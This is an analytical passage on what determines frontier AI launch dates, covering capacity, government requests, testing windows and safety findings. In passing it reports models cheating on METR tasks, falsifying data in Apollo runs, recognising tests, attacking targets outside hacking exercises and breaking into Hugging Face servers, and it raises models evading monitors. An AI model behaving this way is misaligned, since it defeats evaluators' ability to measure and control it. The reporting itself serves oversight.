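OpenAI said the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it has not published the details. Achiam, who had left in July, said that OpenAI had disclosed too little, and that whether such a drastic step was justified depended heavily on the kind of information involved. The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 reported his remarks in *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026).

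Without those details, outsiders can't tell who is right about the dismissals. The effect on other employees matters either way, because the public learns about rushed tests mostly from the people who run them and the evaluators they work with. If staff now believe that such conversations could get them fired, fewer accounts like the one about GPT-4o will come out. A drop in complaints would then be poor evidence that testers were getting more time.

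### How much insiders can know

Testers know how long they had with a model and what they had to leave out, but they are less likely to know why executives chose the date or whether the executives would have moved it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left in April 2024, told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that the company was increasingly marginalising people who worked on AGI safety, the effort to keep future human-level systems from causing catastrophe. He also said he had no access to what went on among its leaders in private. On GPT-4o, the three anonymous sources could describe the pressure on the testers, but the representative is the better witness on the date because he had discussed the schedule with Murati.

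Dissatisfied people are also more likely to leave and to talk to reporters. By Kokotajlo's count, OpenAI had about 30 people working on AGI safety, and only about 16 of them remained by August 2024. He suspected that the others who left shared his concerns, but couldn't speak for all of them. This selection seriously weakens broad judgements about a company's culture. It matters less for the claim that GPT-4o's tests took a week, because that is a question of fact and the company confirmed it. Reporters also hear more about hurried launches than uneventful ones, so one hurried launch in 2024 can't show how often launches are hurried.

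The departing staff's accounts may deserve more weight because leaving meant giving up a lot. Lawfare pointed out that OpenAI was arguably the best place in the world to work for a researcher worried about AI, with the most advanced systems to study and enormous resources. A researcher who leaves such a job probably has a strong reason, but the reason need not be a rushed launch. Some people also leave without criticising the company. When Sutskever left, he wrote that he was "confident" the AGI OpenAI built would be "both safe and beneficial".

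OpenAI used to require departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticise it or mention that the agreement existed. If they broke it, the company could take back shares they had already earned, and staff had heard that anyone who refused to sign would lose their shares too. After the news site Vox revealed the terms, Altman said that he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed", that OpenAI had never used it against anyone, and that the company was changing the paperwork. Some of Kahn's sources insisted on anonymity because they feared losing their shares. So silence or a friendly farewell from someone who left before the change doesn't show that they were satisfied.

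Critics' own shares can raise doubts about them too. 爱范儿 reported that after Robinson's essay, some readers demanded that people who leave AI companies for reasons of conscience disclose how much stock they own and how much they have sold. That seems fair, though employees who stay and defend a launch usually have a financial interest too.

Some of the staff who stayed also disagree with the company's official line. The preparedness representative denied that his team had skimped on GPT-4o's tests, but said that afterwards "we said, 'Let's not do it again.'" Kokotajlo had friends still working on AGI safety at OpenAI, and some members of the disbanded team had moved to similar projects elsewhere in the company. In 2026, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. According to Axios, Helen Toner, a former board member, explained pacing as companies giving themselves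 "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards. Many signatories presumably feared that there might otherwise be too little time, which suggests that the concern extends well beyond those who resigned. But an employee could sign without having seen a rushed launch, and Altman has also backed Amodei's call for the industry to slow down.

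## The sceptics' case: capacity, rivals and governments set the date

Sceptics think the companies and their departing staff both overrate the importance of safety work. In their view, a company launches when it has enough chips, when a rival threatens to take its customers, or when a government allows it. They think the company talks about safety to look responsible and to make its product look powerful.

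The sceptics make one claim about what sets launch dates and another about companies' motives, and either may be true without the other. A company can be sincerely worried about a model even if it is delaying the launch because it is still waiting for chips. It can also exaggerate the danger for publicity while its engineers really are delaying the launch to finish the safeguards.

### Mythos Preview and Fable 5

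On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It gave access only to partners such as Apple and Microsoft and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. *Project Glasswing* (2026) states that Anthropic did not plan to make this model generally available. It adds that the company needed better safeguards before releasing other models of this class, and would first test them on a less dangerous model.

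Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 to the public. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, the upgrade that selected partners received that day. Unlike Mythos 5, Fable 5 routes risky requests about hacking, biology or chemistry to a weaker model, Opus 4.8.

*Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute*, by the analyst Ben Thompson in his newsletter Stratechery, makes the capacity argument. AI companies keep their chips running constantly, so the real cost of using a chip for one model is what it could have earned running another. Thompson wrote that Anthropic was already short of computing capacity for its existing models, and that a wide release of Mythos would have made the shortage much worse. He saw a second commercial reason to restrict Mythos. Rivals can train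 a cheap model on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic had accused three Chinese companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. With fewer users, there is less for rivals to copy, and Anthropic can keep its prices up.

OpenAI repeated the capacity argument in a memo to its investors that same week in April. The memo put OpenAI's 2025 capacity at 1.9 gigawatts and estimated Anthropic's at 1.4. Ghaffary reported in *OpenAI tells investors it has computing advantage over Anthropic* that the memo cited Thompson, and Thompson then quoted a report of the memo in his own article, so the two shouldn't count as independent evidence. OpenAI was also trying to impress investors, and it had to estimate its rival's figure. Total capacity doesn't reveal a shortage unless you also know how much customers are using.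 Ghaffary's report that Anthropic had struggled at times to keep its services online is better evidence of one.

Lee (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* that Anthropic has said it restricted Mythos purely for safety. Lee wrote in May that accusations of other motives had still grown louder, partly because outside analysis suggested that the model was less fearsome than Anthropic had claimed.

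Prices allow a rough check of the capacity explanation. Anthropic planned to charge partners $25 for every million tokens (short pieces of text) that Mythos Preview read and $125 for every million it wrote. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that Fable 5 later cost $10 and $50, twice as much as Opus 4.8. Mythos Preview was therefore five times as expensive as Opus 4.8. Unless it also needed more than five times the computing per token, Anthropic would have earned more per chip by running Mythos than by running Opus, as long as enough customers would pay the price. A chip shortage would then have been a reason to sell Mythos more widely. Anthropic also promised its partners up to $100 million of free use, which is odd for a company with no spare capacity, although it could cap that amount.

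The capacity argument is much stronger for subscriptions, which Thompson singled out, because subscribers pay a flat fee however much they use. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* cites an estimate that a $200 monthly plan buys $8,000 worth of Claude. So a shortage explains why Anthropic might have kept Mythos out of its subscriptions, but not why it refused to sell the model by the token.

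In June, Anthropic rationed Fable 5 in much this way. Subscribers could use it as part of their plans until 22 June and would then have to pay for what they used until Anthropic had enough capacity to put it back in the plans, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026). The sceptics were right that capacity was short, but Anthropic launched anyway, and it could presumably have rationed access in April too.

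Sceptics could reply that Fable 5 may have been cheaper to run than Mythos Preview. Anthropic charged less than half as much for it, and companies short of chips don't usually cut prices. If engineers had found a way to serve the model with fewer chips, capacity and safeguards would have improved over the same nine weeks. The lower price doesn't prove this, because Anthropic may have accepted a smaller profit to win customers.

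Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management, attributed the timing to the model's guardrails, telling Nolan that the company was releasing Fable 5 then "very much due to us feeling more confident" in them. Anthropic later disclosed that in the month before launch it had moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of people working on the safeguards against hacking. Managers seldom do that for work that is ahead of schedule, so the safeguards were probably on or near the critical path. The staffing increase is the best evidence for the company's account, but managers who had already settled on June and found the safeguards running late would have done the same. Anthropic also disclosed the increase while defending Fable 5 after a government order had forced the model offline, which gave it a strong reason to emphasize its safety effort.

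The April restriction had some outside support. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) wrote that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz, but he expected that the caution was warranted here. He cited Anthropic's tests, in which Opus 4.6 turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Maintainers of widely used software had also described a sudden flood of good AI-written reports about flaws in their code.

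Willison thought the restriction would give trusted teams more time to find and fix such flaws. If that is what Anthropic was waiting for, finishing the guardrails sooner would not have brought the launch forward. The guardrails also protect Anthropic's business, because Fable 5 diverts some requests that look like attempts at distillation. So Penn's statement could be accurate even if Thompson was right about the fear of copying.

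### Figures that would decide between the two accounts

Anthropic could largely settle the question by showing how many chips it could have freed for a new model in each week from April to June, how much computing power Mythos Preview and Fable 5 needed per million tokens, and how much use it expected at the prices it was considering. Together, the last two figures give the number of chips a launch would have required.

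Suppose Anthropic could have freed 8,000 chips in April and a launch priced by the token would have required 5,000. The argument that capacity set the date would then fail, even if adding the model to subscriptions would have required 20,000. The argument would look strong if the smallest workable launch needed 12,000 chips and Anthropic could free that many only in June, but it would still depend on when the safeguards first passed their tests. If they passed in mid-May, the last weeks of waiting were for chips, but if they passed in June, the chips and the safeguards were ready at the same time.

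A company partly chooses how many chips to free, as Anthropic's response to a rival's launch showed in July. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came out on 9 July with similar performance to Fable 5 at a third of the cost, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium*. Within ten days, Anthropic had dropped its plan to remove Fable 5 from all subscriptions. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, attributed the original plan to worries about capacity and the reversal to competition. He wondered whether Anthropic would have to cut back on training to free the chips.

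Anthropic kept Fable 5 in its more expensive plans by tightening the limits. It ended a bonus period, which cut ordinary usage limits by a third, and capped Fable 5 use at half of what remained, leaving subscribers with about a third of the earlier allowance. Months later, after Fable 5.2 launched, Anthropic still applied the 50% cap and charged subscribers on cheaper plans separately. A shortage of chips can evidently last for months without stopping new launches. The July episode is good evidence that a rival can change who gets a model and on what terms, but it doesn't show that a rival determined the launch date of 9 June.

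### Looking careful before a stock-market listing

Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026. Nolan reported that Fable 5 came out just over a week after Anthropic confidentially filed its paperwork for the sale. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of AI companies, described the sequence as "scare, hype, release". In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, he wrote that Anthropic's valuation had leapt after its warnings about Mythos, and that the company had then "tacked some guardrails on" and released it. He compared this with 2019, when OpenAI called GPT-2 too dangerous to release. Some of the people behind that announcement, including Dario Amodei, later founded Anthropic.

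The motive is plausible, because investors may pay more for a company whose product sounds powerful and do not want to own one that causes a disaster. But they also want revenue, and a company earns more by launching sooner and refusing fewer requests. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* described both pressures in September. Anthropic had just loosened its safeguards to interfere with 85% fewer medical or biology questions. On the same day, OpenAI warned that Astra's checks might stop legitimate work.

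A listing could thus explain holding a model back, releasing it, tightening its safeguards or loosening them, so the motive is poor evidence about any particular date. Marcus would have a stronger case if someone produced a plan showing that managers had timed the launch around the filing.

Thompson thinks Anthropic's leaders believe what they say about safety, and calls it "the most beautiful coincidence in the world" that their policies are also great for business. He also accepts that the cautious roll-out of Mythos may have been justified. If he is right, there's little point in trying to catch executives in a lie, because sincere people can misjudge which of their reasons mattered most.

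### GPT-5.6 and the White House

Governments can affect a date more directly. In June 2026, shortly after Fable 5 came out, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using it or Mythos 5. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. To comply, it switched both models off for everyone. They returned around the start of July.

The White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI began the preview on 26 June and launched the model 13 days later, on 9 July.

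OpenAI presented the preview as the government's idea, writing that it was starting this way "at their request" and did not want such a process to become the "long-term default", as Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*. Officials dropped their objections on 7 July, after more testing and meetings, according to Axios' *Scoop*. OpenAI announced the same night that it would launch on Thursday. It could hardly have moved so quickly unless nearly everything else was ready.

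But Roytburg and Nolan also reported that OpenAI had planned two more weeks of testing by people before the launch. It had already spent 700,000 GPU hours (hours of work by a single AI chip) on attacking its own system. With 10,000 chips, that would take about three days, whereas it is much harder to squeeze two weeks of human work into less time. Two weeks from 26 June is 10 July, so the two holds look like this:

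Launch = the latest of (7 July for the government, about 10 July for human testing)

The actual date, 9 July, fits either. Removing one hold alone would have saved two or three days at most, while removing both might have allowed a launch in June. In the hypothetical launch, too, removing one hold would have saved little, because the waits for the chips and the repair both ended on day 75.

So it matters when OpenAI decided on those two weeks. If testers had asked for them before the White House called, the government added little or nothing to the delay. If OpenAI added them because it had to wait anyway, the government caused nearly all of the delay. OpenAI's remark that it was "starting with" a preview suggests that it had meant to launch more widely on 26 June, and *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) described the launch as postponed. Altman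 had told staff that he hoped to release the model a "couple of weeks later", but that could have been his estimate of how long either hold would last. A dated copy of the test plan would be better evidence than any of these statements.

OpenAI may also have had a product reason to wait. It launched ChatGPT Work, an agent that runs on GPT-5.6, alongside the model on 9 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*. If the agent wasn't ready in June, managers had less to lose by holding the model until July.

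A White House official denied that the government had decided anything, telling Axios that the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies" and that an executive order of 2 June bars mandatory licensing. That may be right in law, but OpenAI had just seen the government force a rival's best models off the market, so a request carried more weight. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration who had joined OpenAI by September, said the country had an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules.

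Either way, safety was still relevant to the government's part in the delay. Officials asked for the limits because of security concerns, and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model, which was also safety work. Altman said that OpenAI made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration. The GPT-5.6 delay therefore supports the sceptics who say that companies don't fully control their dates, but it counts against those who say that safety is only an excuse.

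Future government reviews need not delay a launch. Under the June order, companies may voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before its release. The review would add no delay if a company handed over a nearly finished model while its own testers still had a month of work left, but it could add the full 30 days if the company waited until they had finished.

### Delays for performance, chips or capacity

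Companies also delay models for reasons that have little to do with safety. In May 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had put off Llama 4 Behemoth, its largest model, because engineers were struggling to improve it enough. That August, the Financial Times reported that the Chinese company DeepSeek had delayed its R2 model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips. Altman gave capacity as one reason for putting off GPT-5. The Information attributed the delay of Google's Gemini Ultra to a problem with languages, while Google cited safety checks.

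| Model | Earlier plan | What happened | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra (Google) | Late 2023 | Launched in February 2024 | Unreliable answers in some languages (The Information); safety checks and further training (Google) |
| Llama 4 Behemoth (Meta) | April 2025 | Put off to June, then to autumn or later | Too little improvement (Wall Street Journal) |
| R2 (DeepSeek) | May 2025 | Still unreleased in mid-August 2025 | Failed training on Huawei chips (Financial Times) |
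| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Within "months" of February 2025 | Put off in April, launched in August 2025 | Difficulty combining features; capacity; a chance to improve the model (Altman) |
| Fable 5 in Anthropic's cheaper plans | Return when capacity allowed | Still cost extra after the launch of Fable 5.2 | Capacity (MacRumors) |

The last row is about wider access to a model already on sale. The other rows show that a frontier model can be months late without any safety problem.

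Comparing the number of these cases with the number of delays that companies blame on safety would not reliably show which cause is more common. Outsiders hear of a delay only if the company had announced a date or somebody leaked one, so a company that keeps its plans secret never appears to be late. The reported reasons are also biased. Executives readily announce that they are waiting for safety tests, but they have less reason to admit that a model is disappointing, which reporters usually learn from unnamed employees. Company statements will therefore tend to overstate the share of safety delays, and leaks may understate it. Gemini Ultra would count as a safety delay in a tally of company statements and as a performance delay in a tally of leaks, and both explanations may have been true.

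## Whether testing gets the time it needs

If safety work set the launch date, the launch would wait until testers finished, but if managers chose the date first, testers would have to cut their work to fit it. Outsiders can partly check which happens, because testers sometimes publish how long they had with a model.

On 11 April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to assess its new models. Eight people familiar with the work told the paper this and said testing had become less thorough, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* added that testers sometimes had less than a week, and quoted a current tester who thought this was the time to be more cautious. OpenAI was preparing to release o3, a model that reasons at length before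 it answers, the following week but had not set a day. It launched o3 on 16 April.

The report compared the days testers had with o3 to the six months OpenAI had spent testing GPT-4, and Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) repeated the comparison as a cut from months to days. This exaggerates the change, because GPT-4's six months included a good deal of ordinary product work. Testing time was already short a year earlier, when OpenAI fitted GPT-4o's final tests into one week.

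Some of the complaints were about what OpenAI hadn't tested. The company had committed to a demanding misuse test, which involves training a copy of the model further on specialised data to see how dangerous it could become. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, it had done this only with older, weaker models. OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, gave such a result for GPT-4o but not for any newer model. A former technical employee also said that OpenAI tested earlier checkpoints instead of the version it released, and called this bad practice.

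OpenAI replied that automation had made testing more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said that no agreed standard required the missing tests and that it published what it did. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the newly updated Preparedness Framework. The framework, however, doesn't say how long a test should last. OpenAI reported in o3's system card that its Safety Advisory Group, working under the new version, found that the model did not reach the High threshold in any category. A few days of testing may be enough for a model well below a threshold, but testers still have to establish that the model is that far below it.

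### How different a checkpoint can be

The claim about checkpoints is easier to examine now than in 2025 because the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested two versions of Claude Mythos Preview on the same task. The task simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person about 20 hours. AISI found that the first version succeeded in 3 of its 10 tries. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later checkpoint finished it in 6 of 10, and that in 3 of 10 attempts it also beat a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had beaten.

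Each version got only ten attempts. If the two versions were equally good and nine of the twenty attempts succeeded in total, luck alone would produce a gap at least this wide about 37% of the time. The second simulation is better evidence of a real difference. Even so, OpenAI was talking about checkpoints saved shortly before a launch, and this pair may have been further apart. The Mythos results show that a company has to measure whether each pair of versions is "nearly identical", which a tester who has only the earlier version can't do.

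### What outside testers had

METR received an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 a week before the model's release in February 2025, according to its account, a copy of which is on Longterm Wiki. Two months later, METR wrote that it had tested o3 and the smaller o4-mini "in a relatively short time", with only simple software for letting the models act, and that more effort would probably have produced higher scores. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reported this just after the Financial Times story, which it seemed to confirm. TechCrunch later clarified, in a correction that appears in All Global News' *OpenAI Partner Limited Testing Time for O3 AI Model*, that METR had not meant it had less time than for o1, the previous major reasoning model. METR's remark is therefore good evidence that testing time was short, but not that it was shrinking.

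Any earlier trend reversed in August 2025. Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* reports that Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, said OpenAI had given outside evaluators much more access to GPT-5 than usual, which allowed "a more meaningful evaluation than with past models".

The fullest public record of a testing window is METR's dated log for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that OpenAI launched on 19 November 2025. METR received an early checkpoint on 4 November and another on 7 November, and learned on 11 November that the second would be the final one. The next day it learned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that it should ideally rerun its evaluations. It sent OpenAI a draft report on 14 November.

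METR had fifteen days with some version of the model, but only two between the warning and the draft. It did repeat the main automated tests. But the many failed attempts its staff read by hand, to see whether the model or the test was at fault, came from an earlier checkpoint, as did three of the five attempts at each of two long programming projects that people had to score. METR did not complain about the time, and the model failed all five attempts at each project, as GPT-5 had, so the late change probably did little harm. With a model closer to a danger level, having only two days could have been a serious problem.

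By 2026, outside testers more often had access to the final version of a model, but they had new trouble getting clear results from it. METR (2026) tested the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol and a copy with fewer restrictions. It wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if those attempts were left out, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. Another week of testing would not have helped much because the problem was with the tasks.

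Apollo Research had three days with a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra, and for two of them it could also read the model's reasoning at high volume. According to OpenAI's system card, Apollo did not regard the low rates of misbehaviour it found as substantial evidence in either direction. It cited the "limited evaluation window" and the model's remarks that it was being tested, which appeared in about half of the samples at the highest reasoning setting.

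AISI tested Astra too. In simulated hacking exercises, the model attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions left internet use open, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. AISI could not tell how much of this behavior was due to Astra noticing that the targets were fake. AISI was still running experiments on that question when OpenAI published the card.

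| Model | Tester | Time with the model | Version tested | Shortage of time or other limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | One week before launch | Earlier checkpoint | Late access, and not to the final version |
| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | METR | "Relatively short" | Pre-launch versions | Simple setups only; higher scores likely with more effort |
| DeepSeek and Qwen models (June 2025) | METR | No deadline; about one workday of effort on each | Released models | Less effort than for some earlier models |
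| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | "A lot more access" than usual | Pre-launch version | None mentioned by Barnes |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | 15 days before launch, 10 before the draft report | Early checkpoint, then the final one | Advice to repeat the tests came two days before the draft |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | METR | Not stated | Final checkpoint | Cheating by the model |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Apollo Research | 3 days | Near-final version | "Limited evaluation window"; model often recognised tests |
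| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | AISI | Not stated | Pre-launch version | Follow-up experiments unfinished |

These are the times given to outside testers. The developers' own teams may have had longer, and OpenAI's clearly did with Astra, because the company had spent several weeks strengthening its protections. A company can spend weeks on its own safety work and still give an outside group only three days at the end.

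### Three explanations

Testing periods could be short because the launch date is fixed, because automation has made tests faster, or because new models differ little from ones testers already know. Each cause should produce different evidence. If a fixed date is the cause, testers will drop some planned tests and report findings after the launch, and managers will refuse requests for more time. If automation is the cause, testers should get through as much as before in fewer days and have little reason to complain. If the steps between models are getting smaller, minor updates should get the shortest testing periods and big advances the longest.

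Some tests are short for other reasons. METR spent about one workday trying to get the best performance out of each DeepSeek and Qwen model in the table, according to its report on them. These Chinese models were already public and their makers weren't involved, so METR had no launch date to meet. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, and its staff presumably had other work to do.

Automation lets testers do more in a few days. Apollo ran one simulated research task 30,000 times with Astra. In the 10,000 runs without a warning about the consequences, the model falsified data 17 times. A tester who could do only 100 runs would have had about a one in six chance of seeing this at all. OpenAI reports that one part of its automated search for ways around Astra's safeguards used about 200,000 GPU-hours.

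But people still have to decide what the results mean. When METR checked GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for cheating, an AI monitor reviewed 385 attempts and flagged 27. Staff read those 27 and found that only 14 were real cases of cheating. The monitor saved them from reading the other 358, but it could miss some cases, since it had caught 95% of known examples in an earlier trial. Apollo completed 30,000 runs and still described its testing window as limited.

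Better models can also make an automated test slower. Astra's attack on a hardened browser took 29 hours. OpenAI's experts then found that the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version, so they had Astra try again, which took another 12 hours. Those 41 hours would take up more than half of a three-day window. The heavier use of AI in testing also raises the question of how independent the tests are. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6 two months after Opus 4.5, and the review *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1* describes the new model as "mostly evaluated by Claude".

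The argument from smaller steps works well for some models. METR had already concluded that modest progress beyond GPT-5 was unlikely to be dangerous in the two ways that concerned it most, automating AI research and surviving independently of people. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it therefore mainly had to check that the progress was modest. The time horizon had risen from 2 hours 17 minutes to 2 hours 42 minutes, in line with the trend. In September 2026, OpenAI gave a similar reason, unrelated to the launch schedule, for skipping the tests for Critical biological ability on GPT-6 Luna, its small, cheap model. Luna had scored below an older model on every test for the High level.

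Small steps add up, though, when models come out every couple of months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that in February 2026 AISI estimated hacking ability was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model is about a third better at hacking than one launched two months earlier, and nearly six times as good as one launched a year earlier. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that estimate. The reasoning also depends on a measure that still works. METR could place GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on its trend line in November 2025, but seven months later the same kind of test gave a range of 11 hours to over 270 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

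Astra fits this explanation least well. OpenAI had classified it as Critical, so it was not a minor update, but Apollo's three days are the shortest stated window before a launch in the table. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a small improvement, got fifteen days. Two windows with different testers are weak evidence, but under this explanation we would expect Astra to have had the longer one.

### Which signs appear

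In the table, METR on o3 and Apollo on Astra both say plainly that time was short. AISI's experiments were unfinished when the release began. OpenAI logged six changes to the Astra card by 29 September, and none mentions the outcome of those experiments. This looks like the second sign of a fixed date, a finding that arrives too late. But it is ambiguous, because good tests usually raise new questions, and a company that waited to answer all of them would never launch anything. AISI's question was still important, because the result is much less worrying if Astra attacks outside targets only when it knows they are fake.

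Dropped tests are harder to see in the table. The best example is still the Financial Times report that OpenAI had promised to test specially trained copies of its models but apparently stopped with newer ones. A lack of time may have been the reason, but these tests are also expensive, and OpenAI did run them on its open-weight model that August.

Publishing test findings after launch may have become rarer. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* dates its report on GPT-4o to August 2024, about three months after the model's launch, and its reports on GPT-4.5, o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to the day each model launched. These dates don't show whether OpenAI held the launches for the reports or METR hurried to finish in time.

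No tester in the table reports being refused more time, which would be the clearest sign that testing gets too little. But outsiders might not hear of a refusal. METR tested both GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol under confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve what it published. METR says the review did not alter its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on private information. Testers who want access to the next model also have a reason to keep quiet about a refusal.

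Some short testing windows are evidence against the sceptics' view that companies mostly wait for chips. A company that must wait two more weeks for computing capacity could let Apollo keep testing for those two weeks without delaying the launch. If it stops the tests after three days, either nobody thought to extend them or the model was otherwise ready to launch. The pressure to cut testing short is greatest when testing is the last thing holding up the launch, so a hurried test may mean that safety work would have set the launch date if managers had allowed it more time.

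More testing time would not have settled everything. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* reports that Apollo could not produce meaningful results when it tested Claude Opus 4.6, because the model was too often aware of being tested. METR wrote after GPT-5.6 Sol that a test before launch cannot establish whether models are merely getting better at evading their monitors, because answering that question requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. METR now proposes to study how developers use their models internally, including the incidents they record. This work could begin long before anyone picks a launch date.

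## Whether a safety finding has moved a release: the cases of 2026

Even testers who get only a few days with a model can find a problem serious enough to delay its launch. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed GPT-6 Astra after tests of its hacking ability, and in September it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved. At the end of November, Anthropic stopped general releases of new frontier models.

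### GPT-6 Astra, 7 August to 3 September

In July, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's servers during a test. Astra was not one of them, but OpenAI paused some of its work, including part of Astra's training, while it secured its systems. On the night of 6 August, after several days of internal tests, the company concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had a Critical level of hacking ability. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), without giving a launch date. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, and increased its testing of the safeguards a release would need.

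A White House official said OpenAI had told the administration "of their plans to delay the release", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, did not slow down. Axios later reported that on 14 August Anthropic said it didn't need to pause work on its most capable models as long as it followed its own safeguards.

On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical, said it had delayed parts of the model's development and release, and judged the new safeguards sufficient. Two days later it gave Astra to a limited set of organisations. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reported that subscribers to ChatGPT's paid plans would get it within days. Irregular, a security firm that tested Astra before the release, found that it solved 86 of 226 challenges in real software and hardware,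 while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but that Astra never broke into a fully hardened target.

The limited release came 27 days after the first notice. This isn't necessarily the length of the delay, because OpenAI had not published an earlier date, but it does set a limit. Astra was still unreleased on 7 August, so the finding can't have held up the limited release by more than this:

0 ≤ delay caused by the finding ≤ 27 days

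The true figure is probably below 27, because OpenAI still described Astra as an upcoming model on 7 August and presumably had other preparations to finish. It is probably also above zero. On 1 September, an OpenAI spokesperson told reporters that the release had been "delayed a certain number of weeks" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*). This goes further than the company's own post, which mentioned only "parts" of the release. The White House official's remark also supports a delay, but it isn't independent evidence, because he was repeating what OpenAI had told the administration. His remark does suggest that OpenAI had at least a rough earlier date in mind, since a company can't plan to delay a release it hasn't scheduled.

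The spokesperson said the launch was delayed because OpenAI had paused everything after the Hugging Face break-in and had then taken extra time to make sure the launch was safe. Both reasons concern safety, but only the extra time could be a response to what testers found in Astra. The pause followed an accident with other models and would have slowed Astra regardless of its own test results. OpenAI has not said how many weeks of the delay came from each.

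### Other explanations for the 27 days

A government review alone could explain the launch date if OpenAI gave officials Astra on 7 August, the day it announced the finding. The June executive order asked companies to hand over new models 30 days before general release, according to *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, an issue of the AI safety newsletter AISN. Thirty days from 7 August is 6 September, and paying customers were expecting Astra in the days after 3 September.

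It isn't clear that OpenAI did so. On 7 August it wrote that it "will work with" government agencies to test the model, which suggests that the tests had not begun. Axios reported the same day that companies did not yet know how long a review would take or how to approach the government about one. The match could easily be a coincidence, because almost any launch in early September would have fallen about 30 days after the notice. The date officials received Astra would be much better evidence.

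There were also signs that OpenAI was short of computing capacity. It released Astra in stages, and the monitors that run whenever the model uses tools need a lot of computing power. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra to subscribers and developers on the same day in November. By OpenAI's figures, the newer model did somewhat better than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. If it costs less because it needs less computing power, the slower roll-out in September may have been due to a shortage that had eased by November.

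But a company that is short of chips can still start with a few customers, as OpenAI did on 3 September. A shortage therefore better explains the days between the limited and wider releases than the weeks before the limited one. Caution could also explain those days, since a limited release lets engineers see how new safeguards perform before millions of people test them. Safety work may also have caused some of the shortage, because monitoring uses chips that could have served customers.

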